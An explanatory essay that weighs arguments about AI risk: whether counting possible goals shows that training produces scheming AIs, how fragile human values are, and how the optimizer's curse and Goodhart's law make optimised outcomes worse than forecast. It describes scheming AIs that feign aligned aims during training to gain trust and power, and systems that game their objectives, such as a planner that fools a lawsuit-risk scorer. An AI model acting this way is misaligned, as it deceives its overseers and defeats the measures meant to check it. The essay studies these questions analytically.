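Their example is an experiment in which a network learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A rule that gets all 992 right can assign any answer to the other 99,999,008 pairs, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ different rules fit the training data perfectly. A rule picked at random from these would have about a one in $10^{43}$ chance of getting ten new problems right. Yet the trained network could add numbers it had not seen.

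Networks can represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on new cases. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right. Many of the bad networks had internal numbers quite close to those of the good one, so ordinary training had passed near them without ending up there. Larger networks can represent more of the bad rules, but they usually generalise better.

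Belrose and Pope conclude that you can't predict which kind of network training will produce by working out which kind is more numerous. They attribute this mistake to the principle of indifference, which also leads to Bertrand's paradox. They were responding to the fear of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for aims of its own. Carlsmith had argued in a report that many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would make an honest AI do well in training. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AIs will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

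### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answered with an analogy in which Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should give a substantial probability to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. You then learn that last week he could have chosen from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the options would have misled you about last week, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change your estimate about the restaurant much.

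Similarly, he thinks that before anyone had tried neural networks, it might have been reasonable to expect them to overfit. Learning that they don't would count against scheming if it showed that training favours some property that schemers lack, and he asks what that property is. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers may also be simple, because they can have almost any goal, so the goal could be very short.

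Carlsmith's reply succeeds against the claim that counting provides *no* evidence. But it supports only a moderate probability, and he calls his version of the argument "not especially principled". In the addition example, counting gave odds of about $10^{43}$ to one against getting ten new problems right. Nobody should have bet at those odds even before the first experiment, because nobody could have been nearly that sure that training picks rules at random. A count can be a reason to take a possibility seriously without showing how probable it is. So it can't justify the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

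Other defenders have changed what they count. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, agreed that counting rules is a mistake, but said that his own arguments concern the settings of a network's internal numbers. Many different settings produce the same simple rule, so simple rules account for a larger share of the possible settings. Counting settings can therefore correctly predict that networks will learn to add.

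This repair answers the parallel argument, but defenders now have the much harder job of showing that harmful goals take up more of the space of settings than acceptable ones. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about power-seeking, has since joked that he wrote two papers on irrelevant counting arguments. He thinks that anyone who could tell which kind of goal takes up more of the space could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of deep learning. According to Turner, Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the space well enough yet.

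### From scheming to outcomes

Belrose and Pope's main point is that the number of possibilities of each kind doesn't by itself determine which kind is selected. They were writing about which AIs training produces, but the point also applies to which outcomes an AI produces, the subject of premise 3.

The encouraging evidence about training is harder to apply to strong optimisers. It shows that networks do well on new cases that are fairly similar to their training examples, but a strong optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

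One of Belrose and Pope's own examples illustrates this. In it, a hospital planning system uses a language model to suggest N plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past lawsuits, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice claim, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is enormous, they expect the system to pick plans that fool the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They don't expect it to pick plans to blackmail the management or hack the hospital's computers, because blackmail and hacking aren't the features that best distinguish safe plans from risky ones in the training data.

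Belrose and Pope may be right about the blackmail. But the patients in their example still don't get their operations, because the system searched more plans. This is a small unforeseen maximum with a low true value. They have given a good reason to doubt that every badly aimed optimiser will try to seize power, but they accept that harder search can make results worse.

### Proteins, bridges and faces

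In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for AI doom with a popular argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that working proteins are so rare among possible chains of amino acids that chance could never have produced one. They put the odds as low as one in $10^{150}$, or compare the event to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747.

The calculation leaves out natural selection, which keeps the useful changes from each generation, and the tendency of working proteins to resemble other working proteins. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get from one to the other without starting again. Gyges thinks AI developers also build on what they already have, using human data and modifying systems they have studied, so the number of alien minds that could exist in principle matters very little.

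As evidence that Yudkowsky relies on a random draw, Gyges quotes his 2013 statement that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we consider worthwhile. Yudkowsky was describing what would happen if the goal were random, without claiming that a real AI's goal would be. Gyges also claims that Yudkowsky and his followers don't really know why they expect doom if counting isn't the reason. This is unfair to Soares, who argued that human concern for others came from particular features of our evolution that AI training doesn't share. That argument may be wrong, but it is based on causes rather than counting. Gyges's criticism is stronger for the phrase "vanishingly unlikely", which is hard to justify without something like a count.

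The comparison with proteins also doesn't show that a nonrandom search will produce results that are good for people. Natural selection explains why organisms have proteins that work, but a protein that works extremely well for a virus can be terrible for the person who catches it. Whether the results are good for people depends on what the search selects for. Gyges answers that engineers choose the targets and take most of the data from people. He concedes that training on something like pure mathematics would pass on few human values, and that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

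A commenter on an online forum made a similar point about bridges. Most possible bridges would fall down, but you could keep making money by betting that newly finished ones will stay up. Another participant objected that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for a superintelligence. Someone else asked whether bridges hadn't often collapsed in the thousands of years before engineers had exact models.

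The first commenter added that counting helps persuade people who don't believe failure is possible. It helps to tell a colleague who can't imagine a bridge falling down that most possible designs would, but if she already knows that bridges can fall, it is better to show her the crack in the pillar. Similarly, counting is useful against someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be kind. Most people who are optimistic about AI believe something else, such as that training on human data will work reasonably well, and they need to hear what is wrong with the training.

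Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that if value is fragile because a mind without boredom would ruin the future, then human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But software trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and a person trying to write down all human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods had changed.

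Face-generating software gives us good reason to doubt that a trained objective will miss human values in the way a random one would. When the software makes a mistake, the result tends to be a face with a small defect, while a random arrangement of coloured dots looks like static. But the software is designed to produce typical faces. If you searched all possible images for the one that a face-recognition program scores highest as a face, you might get something very odd, even if the program did well on photographs.

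In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky now describes the problem in roughly this way. He says current methods are too poor to produce an AI that cares about nearly everything we value but leaves out music. He expects training to get some parts of the objective roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the maximum of the learned objective to be very different from what the designers hoped. Grace's example of noses doesn't refute this version of the claim, but the claim still needs evidence about what that maximum would be.

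### Are other people as dangerous as an AI?

The random-point formula sets no minimum difference in values, so it implies that you should fear other people almost as much as an AI. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who, after long reflection, have slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure. According to the formula, each of them should expect a universe optimised by one of the others to be worthless. The formula also implies that you should fear yourself next year, if reading a book or falling in love has changed your values, and that you could safely give absolute power only to yourself as you are now.

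Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. The test challenges premise 3 by showing what follows if the premise is applied to every difference in values. It doesn't affect premise 2, because most possible outcomes could be terrible no matter who chose among them.

A supporter could accept the conclusion and say that no human should have that much power either. Many people would agree, but the danger would then come from concentrated power as well as from AI's values. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them can rearrange the universe alone. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that if every additional being with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and he thought it wasn't. Carlsmith warns, however, that having many powerful AIs wouldn't necessarily help, because humans could still do badly if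 all the AIs were indifferent to us.

A supporter could instead say that people's values are close enough to avoid the problem, perhaps because nearly everyone would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls such agreement a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and reflection might not change that.

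An AI's values may only need to be similar to human values, not identical. Grace thinks of human values as a region instead of a single point, because even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how her reflection went. An AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than a stranger in charge of the future. Anyone arguing for doom therefore has to show that the AI's values would fall too far outside the region, not just that the match would be imperfect.

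They might well do so. Carlsmith accepts that AIs differ from us psychologically much more than we differ from one another. But anyone who gives this as the reason has limited premise 3 to sufficiently large differences, and now needs evidence about how large the difference between AIs and us would be, and how large a difference is too large.

### Why training might not correct a wrong goal

The best defence of the argument tries to explain why an AI's objective would differ from V. Yudkowsky points out that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". If an AI is wrong about how steel behaves, for example, its bridges will fall down. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in training, so the AI may become steadily more capable while its goal stays wrong.

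The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar puzzle about frogs. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that aims at flies will catch as many as one that aims at black dots. Both frogs eat equally well, so natural selection can't favour either. Fodor took this to be a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no exact fact about which one the frog is aiming at. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of AI training.

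That seems right for a frog that stays in its pond, but a strong optimiser might change its environment. If it could make black dots more easily than it could find flies, it would matter a great deal whether it wanted dots or flies.

Langosco and colleagues (2023) saw something like this on a small scale when they trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. A reader of Belrose and Pope's post cited this result because the agent then learned to go for the coin, even though many bizarre rules would also have fitted the new games. But the fix was easy because people could see both the coin and the mistake.

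The same reader objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's online answer that an AI may end up with the wrong goal "because there are many ways to perform well in training". There are many ways for any trained system to do so, including programs that recognise speech. Chatbots trained to follow instructions mostly in English can follow them in other languages too. If having many ways to perform well meant that training couldn't produce what we wanted, neither speech recognition nor these chatbots would work.

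A defender of counting replied that goals are different once an AI is clever enough to scheme. A speech recognition program that has learned the wrong rule will make mistakes when tested. But an AI that wanted anything badly enough, even to make the universe as black as possible, would have a reason to give the right answers during training so that people would trust it later. Its good test results would then be almost no evidence about its goal. The defender agreed that if such scheming were impossible for other reasons, counting would provide negligible evidence for doom.

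This defence isn't circular, because it explains how a wrong goal could survive training unnoticed, without assuming from the start that the AI's goal is wrong. But the explanation doesn't show that a wrong goal is probable. If 50 goals fit the training equally well and the engineers intended one of them, the chance that the AI has the intended goal is one in 50 only if training is equally likely to produce each of them.

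### How exact does an AI's goal have to be?

In a 2025 essay about how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe, Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, most of what Yudkowsky says about fragile value. He grants that if an AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal with enormous power, the resulting world would be roughly worthless to us. He also thinks AIs built with current methods may well have strange motives. But he doesn't think it follows that they will be catastrophic, because engineers can try to build AIs that follow instructions safely, without giving them goals for the whole future.

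Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging whether something fits a concept and maximising how well it fits. A program can recognise new photographs of cats very reliably even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours. If you ask for the most cat-like image possible, those differences are more likely to matter. He thinks refusing to do something dangerous is more like recognising a cat. An honest person rules out lying and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action.

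Suppose that instead of honesty, an AI has a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some peculiar cases. The difference might do no harm, just as you can trust two friends who would disagree about whether some far-fetched trick counted as a lie. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a worthless future, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong rule against seizing power leads to disaster.

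If he is right, premise 3 applies to fewer AIs than its supporters suppose. The premise is most plausible for an AI that ranks whole futures and picks the best by its own standard, and much less plausible for one that refuses certain actions and otherwise follows instructions.

But people will want AIs to pursue goals and also obey limits. A company might tell an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law. The harder the AI works at making money, the more often the law will get in its way, and it may find an equally harmful method that the law doesn't forbid. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, particularly if the AI has many ways to gain power. He thinks it is more manageable for AIs of intermediate ability, which people can restrict and test, than for a superintelligence. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are cleverer than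 us and have strange motives, and he wants to avoid having to do so.

He also objects to the idea that training can't produce good behaviour in new situations because too many rules fit the data. Existing systems often behave well in situations that weren't in their training. Anyone making this argument would have to explain that success before they could predict failure in the cases that matter.

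### Who has to prove what

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have no evidence for their central claim. The three founded the company Mechanize, and their essay opens by saying critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They quote Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI could act friendly for many reasons, and that most possible goals related to acting friendly would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

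Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office may be generous, or she may be trying to poison everyone. Perhaps most possible goals that involve sharing biscuits aren't generous. You eat the biscuits anyway, because you have no specific reason to suspect her.

The example shows again that counting motives is a poor way to judge them. But you trust your colleague partly because you know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison one another, and you know much less about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies train chatbots repeatedly until they sound friendly, so sounding friendly is weak evidence that they are friendly. Likewise, the biscuits might be weaker evidence of your colleague's goodwill if she would have lost her job for not bringing any.

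Barnett and colleagues also say the theory can't be tested, because its authors treat bad behaviour as confirmation and explain good behaviour away. Carlsmith similarly criticises people who learn from an AI's bad behaviour but not its good behaviour. But bad behaviour can reasonably count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AI behaves well in 99% of conversations and a dangerous one in 90%. A bad conversation is then ten times as likely with the dangerous AI, while a good one is only 1.1 times as likely with the safe AI.

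But good conversations should still count as some evidence that an AI is safe. If 100 conversations were independent and all went well, together they would favour the safe AI by nearly 14,000 to one. They wouldn't be independent if the AI was scheming, because it would behave well in all of them for the same reason. Someone who gives good behaviour no weight therefore has to assume that the AI is scheming, or would be if it were able to, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

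Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely if ever caught AIs plotting to kill everyone. One reader replied that such plots might appear only in much more capable systems, and that it is silly to reject a logical argument just because it isn't an experiment. The reply is fair but incomplete. A logical argument can show what would follow if an AI had a certain kind of goal, but we need some other reason to think that it would have such a goal.

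*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the forum post that compared spaces of goals to map projections, gives the general argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X *unless* we have a strong reason to expect a Y. This condition lets each side start from a position that suits it and ask the other for proof. Someone who starts from the rarity of good goals will want a strong reason to think that training finds one, while someone who starts from the good behaviour of today's chatbots will want specific evidence that this behaviour will stop.

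The two sides make different claims, and neither can support its own just by choosing a starting assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. To defend this, they have to show that training leads to deadly goals nearly every time, not just that it could lead to a wrong one. A company that says its AI is safe also has to support that claim, and finding a flaw in someone else's argument for doom isn't enough.

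Belrose and Pope also need more than their parallel argument to justify putting the probability of scheming at 0.1% or less. If an argument for scheming fails, we are left with whatever probability we had reason to assign without it, which need not be very low. They briefly offer some evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose answers change little when the question changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith found this sort of evidence more interesting than the dispute about counting, but Belrose and Pope left the details for a later post.

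## Why unforeseen outcomes may be worse than forecast

A forecast can be too optimistic because people may fail to think of options they would dislike, and because they tend to overrate whichever option looks best. These habits don't depend on how common good outcomes are or what training does to an AI, but either would make surprises worse, on average, than people expected.

### Options that people don't think of

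In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky suggests that people search for options they would like without considering the terrible ones. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, probably wouldn't consider a stick of dynamite. This saves effort when people are choosing for themselves. But someone who predicts an AI's behaviour in the same way will miss options that suit the AI and that she would hate. Asked how a machine could produce more smiles, she thinks of making people happy, not of giving them regular doses of heroin. This could be why designers overlook an unforeseen maximum.

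Yudkowsky also suggests that people rarely think of weird options unless they try to. Hardly any everyday problems are solved with tiny molecular objects, so molecular smiley faces don't come to mind, whether or not anyone would like them.

If people miss options because they would dislike them, the missed options will be worse on average than the ones they think of. Missing options only because the options are odd makes the missed ones odder on average, but no worse unless odd options also tend to be bad.

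Suppose there are 100 options, half of them good and half bad, and people think of 50% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options people think of | 25 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Options they miss | 25 | 47.5 | 66% |

Now suppose that people miss options only because they are odd, and that good and bad options are equally likely to be odd. If people think of 30% of each kind, they miss 35 good options and 35 bad ones, so bad options still make up 50% of those missed.

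The direction of the first result doesn't depend on the even split. If people think of a fraction g of the good options and b of the bad ones, the odds that a missed option is bad are the original odds multiplied by

$$\frac{1-b}{1-g}.$$

This ratio is more than 1 whenever people think of a smaller fraction of the bad options than of the good ones, and in the example it is 1.9. But if 95% of all options were good, then at that ratio only 9% of the options people miss would be bad, compared with 5% of all options, and most surprises would still be pleasant.

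The size of the effect also depends on what share of the options people think of, which is small for strong optimisers. Someone might think of half the good ways to open a jar, but nobody could think of half the good options that a powerful AI would search. Suppose people think of only 1% of the good options and 0.1% of the bad ones, and that the full set is again split evenly between good and bad. Bad options make up 9% of their list, as before, but only 50.2% of the options they miss. Thinking of good options more readily has barely changed the mix of missed options. The forecast is too optimistic because people have treated their list as a fair sample of everything the AI might do.

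Filtered imagination can explain why an unforeseen outcome would be worse than forecast. But we also need a reason to think that many of the available options are bad before we can conclude that the outcome will probably be bad.

### Can people imagine what they wouldn't want?

Yudkowsky points out that his explanation seems to prove too much. If people could only think of options they would like, chess players could never work out their opponents' best moves, but good players do this all the time. He replies that seeing a problem from someone else's point of view may take a deliberate mental step, which people who feel warmly towards an AI may not take. They may also find some points of view much easier to adopt than others. People can easily imagine an opponent who wants to beat them, or even an AI that hates them, but they may struggle to imagine one that wants tiny smiley faces, because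 their ancestors never dealt with anyone who wanted that.

This reply saves the explanation but makes it apply less widely. Someone who thinks of AI as an enemy may find harmful options easier to imagine than helpful ones. If she thought of half the bad options and 5% of the good ones, 66% of the options she missed would be good. The explanation works best for people who are fond of a proposal, which usually includes whoever made it.

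The evidence is thin, and Arbital presents these ideas as speculation about why people make a mistake, not as proof that they have made one. Yudkowsky gives a historical example in an earlier essay, *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would evolve to limit their breeding to avoid running out of prey. Michael Wade later created laboratory conditions in which evolution favoured whatever helped the group, and his beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists had picked a solution that would appeal to a human tribe, then found reasons why evolution would produce it.

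The example fits his account, but eating the neighbours' daughters is strange as well as horrible, so we can't tell whether the biologists missed it because it was strange or because it was horrible. The example of the molecular smiley faces has the same problem. A better test would be to ask people how a machine might reach some goal, and see whether they miss strange but pleasant options as often as strange and unpleasant ones.

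People may also not search at all for other ways an AI could achieve an objective. Yudkowsky observes that they often seem to notice that making people happy would produce smiles and stop there, as if the AI wanted only a few smiles. Their forecast would then be too optimistic simply because the one option they considered was the pleasant one that made them like the objective, so it was likely to be better than average.

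### The optimiser's curse

Even if people thought of every option, they would still have to estimate how good each one was. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of their estimates is biased.

Postdecision surprise is the difference between the value you get and the value you estimated. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* traces the term to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. The optimizer's curse is that this surprise is negative on average.

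In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the three is usually positive and averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2.

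Options usually differ in value, so suppose the traveller is choosing between ten hotels in Rome. Their true values, V, are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her estimate of each is S = V + X, where X is an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation.

1. When you add independent quantities, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variance of S is therefore 2, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.
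2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning hotel's estimate therefore averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18.
3. True values and errors are equally spread out, so on average each contributes half of any estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{1}{1+1}\,s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

4. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.09.

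She expects a hotel worth 2.18 and gets one worth 1.09, which is disappointing but far better than the 0 she would average by choosing at random.

Unbiased estimates can still mislead the traveller. "Unbiased" means that if you estimated the same hotel's value many times, the errors would average out to zero. But the traveller knows the estimate and not the value, and among hotels with an estimate of 2, the average true value is 1. Eric Neyman explains in *How much do you believe your results?* that you should apply the same proportional discount to every result, not only the best one. The best one disappoints most because halving a larger estimate reduces it by more.

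The next table shows what happens as the traveller considers more hotels.

| Number of hotels | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | True value of the best hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The more she searches, the better her hotel will be, but the more disappointed she will be with it. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman likewise says that the chooser isn't making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of how well they will turn out is too optimistic. So the optimizer's curse alone shows that the result will be worse than forecast, not that strong optimisation does harm.

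The curse can still cause harm if people compare an inflated estimate with something whose value they know. Suppose the traveller already has a booking that she knows is worth 1.5. If she gives it up for a hotel estimated at 2.18, she will be worse off by 0.41 on average. Someone deciding whether to replace a tolerable present with the most impressive plan available could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

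Disappointment shrinks when the options differ greatly, because the best one then usually wins on merit. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples with three options, the true values are evenly spaced and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. If neighbouring options are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and you choose the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) thanks a reader for pointing out the error, which had made the curse look milder than it is.)

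### Unfamiliar options are harder to judge

The examples so far assume that you can judge every option equally well. A reader of Muehlhauser's post described a game in which you can't. You choose one of ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50 coins, and its label is exactly right. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, so a player tempted by the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

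This links unfamiliarity to disappointment, because people usually find unfamiliar things harder to judge. Suppose the traveller is choosing from ten ordinary hotels and ten converted lighthouses, and has never stayed in a lighthouse. Both groups are equally good on average and equally varied, but her errors in judging quality have a standard deviation of 1 for the hotels and 3 for the lighthouses.

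| | Highest estimate | True value of that option |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hotels | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Ten lighthouses | 4.87 | 0.49 |

If she picks the place with the highest estimate, it will usually be a lighthouse. On average, the lighthouse she rates highest is worth over 4 less than she expects, and less than half as much as the hotel she rates highest. So unfamiliar choices can turn out worse on average than familiar ones, even if unfamiliar things are just as good in general. This happens because she treats a wild guess and a careful estimate alike. Her top-rated lighthouse is still better on average than a place chosen at random.

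### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. In the hotel example, fewer than one error in 30,000 is above 4. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values, though still rare, are much more common than this. More precisely, the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size increases. Financial losses and earthquake sizes are often said to be heavy-tailed.

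Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the traveller's estimates contains a gross mistake, and that these mistakes have a standard deviation of 100. With ten hotels, there is a 99% chance that she makes no such mistake, so her choice is worth almost as much as before. With 10,000 hotels, she will make about ten, and the winner will nearly always be a hotel that she has enormously overrated. Its true value will average less than 0.1, compared with 2.72 without the gross mistakes, so by searching more she loses nearly all the benefit of choosing. A truly heavy-tailed distribution contains mistakes of every size, so she can't solve the problem by searching even more.

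Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa describe the general result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. If V and X are independent, the errors are heavy-tailed enough and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

So if the errors are heavy-tailed, insisting on higher and higher estimates leaves you with the random draw in Carlsmith's formula, because a huge estimate most likely comes from a single enormous error. If the errors are light-tailed, as normal errors are, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. When both are normal, for example, a huge estimate most likely combines a fairly large true value with a fairly large error.

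In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate when stricter selection could become counterproductive if errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, and have thicker tails than the true values. Their analysis suggests that if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with true values, choosing from less than about the top half can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

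Selection is "counterproductive" here if being less selective would give a better result. As long as errors are independent of true values, selection can't make the expected result worse than choosing at random, because better options are always at least as likely to get a high estimate. This is no longer guaranteed if bad options attract larger errors. If the worst hotels in Rome buy the most fake reviews, the top-rated hotel may well be worse than one chosen at random.

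Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a case of this kind. True values have a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1, and options with lower true values tend to have larger errors. As the optimiser selects for higher estimates, the expected true value falls towards 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit although the estimates are unbiased at every level of true value. In both cases a strong optimiser does worse than a random choice, but only because the errors are related to true value in a particular way. Whether real errors are like this is an empirical question.

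*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) offers a little evidence about errors in AI training. It studied two reward models, which are programs that learn from people's judgements to score a chatbot's answers. The models scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But both reward models were fairly small, and one of the tests was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality, and that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors.

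### Correcting the forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before you see any estimates. In the hotel example, the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The traveller then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and halves every estimate. She chooses the same hotel but expects it to be worth 1.09 instead of 2.18, which is correct on average.

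She doesn't need a further correction for having picked the winner. Let $\hat{v}_i$ be the expected true value of hotel i, given the prior and all the estimates. If her choice, $i^*$, depends only on the estimates, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*} - \hat{v}_{i^*} \mid S_1,\ldots,S_n] = 0$$

whatever the estimates are. She will still be surprised by individual hotels, but pleasant and unpleasant surprises will balance out.

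This correction improves the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged if all the estimates are equally reliable. If some are less reliable than others, it can improve the choice too. The traveller should halve her estimates for the hotels but divide her estimates for the lighthouses by ten, because the errors in the lighthouse estimates have nine times the variance of the lighthouses' true values. Her highest lighthouse estimate then drops from 4.87 to 0.49, and she books the hotel.

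Sometimes a higher estimate should make you expect less. Neyman imagines reading the results of medical trials without knowing how reliable each one is. A moderately good result is encouraging, but an astonishing one probably comes from an unreliable trial. With his assumptions, the expected true value is highest, at 0.57, when the result is about 2.8.

One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that adjusted estimates are still estimates, so the problem might come back. It does if the prior is wrong. Suppose the hotels' true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the traveller halves her estimates when she should divide them by five. The highest estimate averages 1.72, so she expects 0.86 but gets 0.34 on average. Halving still removes most of the disappointment, because without it she would have expected 1.72.

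She could do better by learning about the prior from the estimates. If she knows that her errors have a variance of 1 and sees that her estimates have a variance of 1.25, she can infer that the true values have a variance of about 0.25. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler and his own research group independently used this sort of method. The method needs enough comparable options and a reasonable idea of how large the errors are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that this form of Goodhart's law looks like the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but that the necessary calculation often isn't feasible.

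The correction also can't be applied directly to options that nobody has thought of, because they have no estimates to adjust. A designer who knows that her imagination filters out bad options could give some probability to "the AI does something I haven't considered". But she would then need a prior for how good that action is likely to be, and she couldn't get one by halving her estimate of the best plan on her list.

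## When optimising an imperfect objective harder makes things worse

The mistakes considered so far were about how good an option is. An objective can also be wrong because it leaves out something people care about, and a harder search may then use that thing up. This harm can happen even if most possible outcomes are good and everyone can foresee the result.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control things. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a later version, that targets make bad measures.

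*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising an imperfect objective harder can make things worse. One is regressional Goodhart, in which choosing the highest score also selects for error, as in the optimiser's curse. In another, causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it measured, as when a teacher improves her pupils' marks by altering them. In a third, adversarial Goodhart, somebody else exploits the measure. The usual story is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them.

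Extremal Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law most relevant to strong optimisation. A measure that is a good guide in ordinary conditions may be a bad one at extreme values, because conditions there are different. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses height as a guide to basketball skill. Taller people tend to be better players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

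Extremal Goodhart sometimes happens because people fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of cases, as when a straight line matches a short stretch of a curve. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system is scaled up.

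However, an extreme score doesn't have to come with a terrible outcome. In Garrabrant's mathematical example, U and V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points within a fixed distance r of the average are possible. An optimiser that samples a few points and picks the one with the highest U usually gets a high V as well. As it samples more, its choice moves towards the possible point with the highest U. At that point U is r above average but V is only average, so the optimiser does no better on V than a random draw. It would do worse only if raising U lowered V.

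### When more of one thing means less of another

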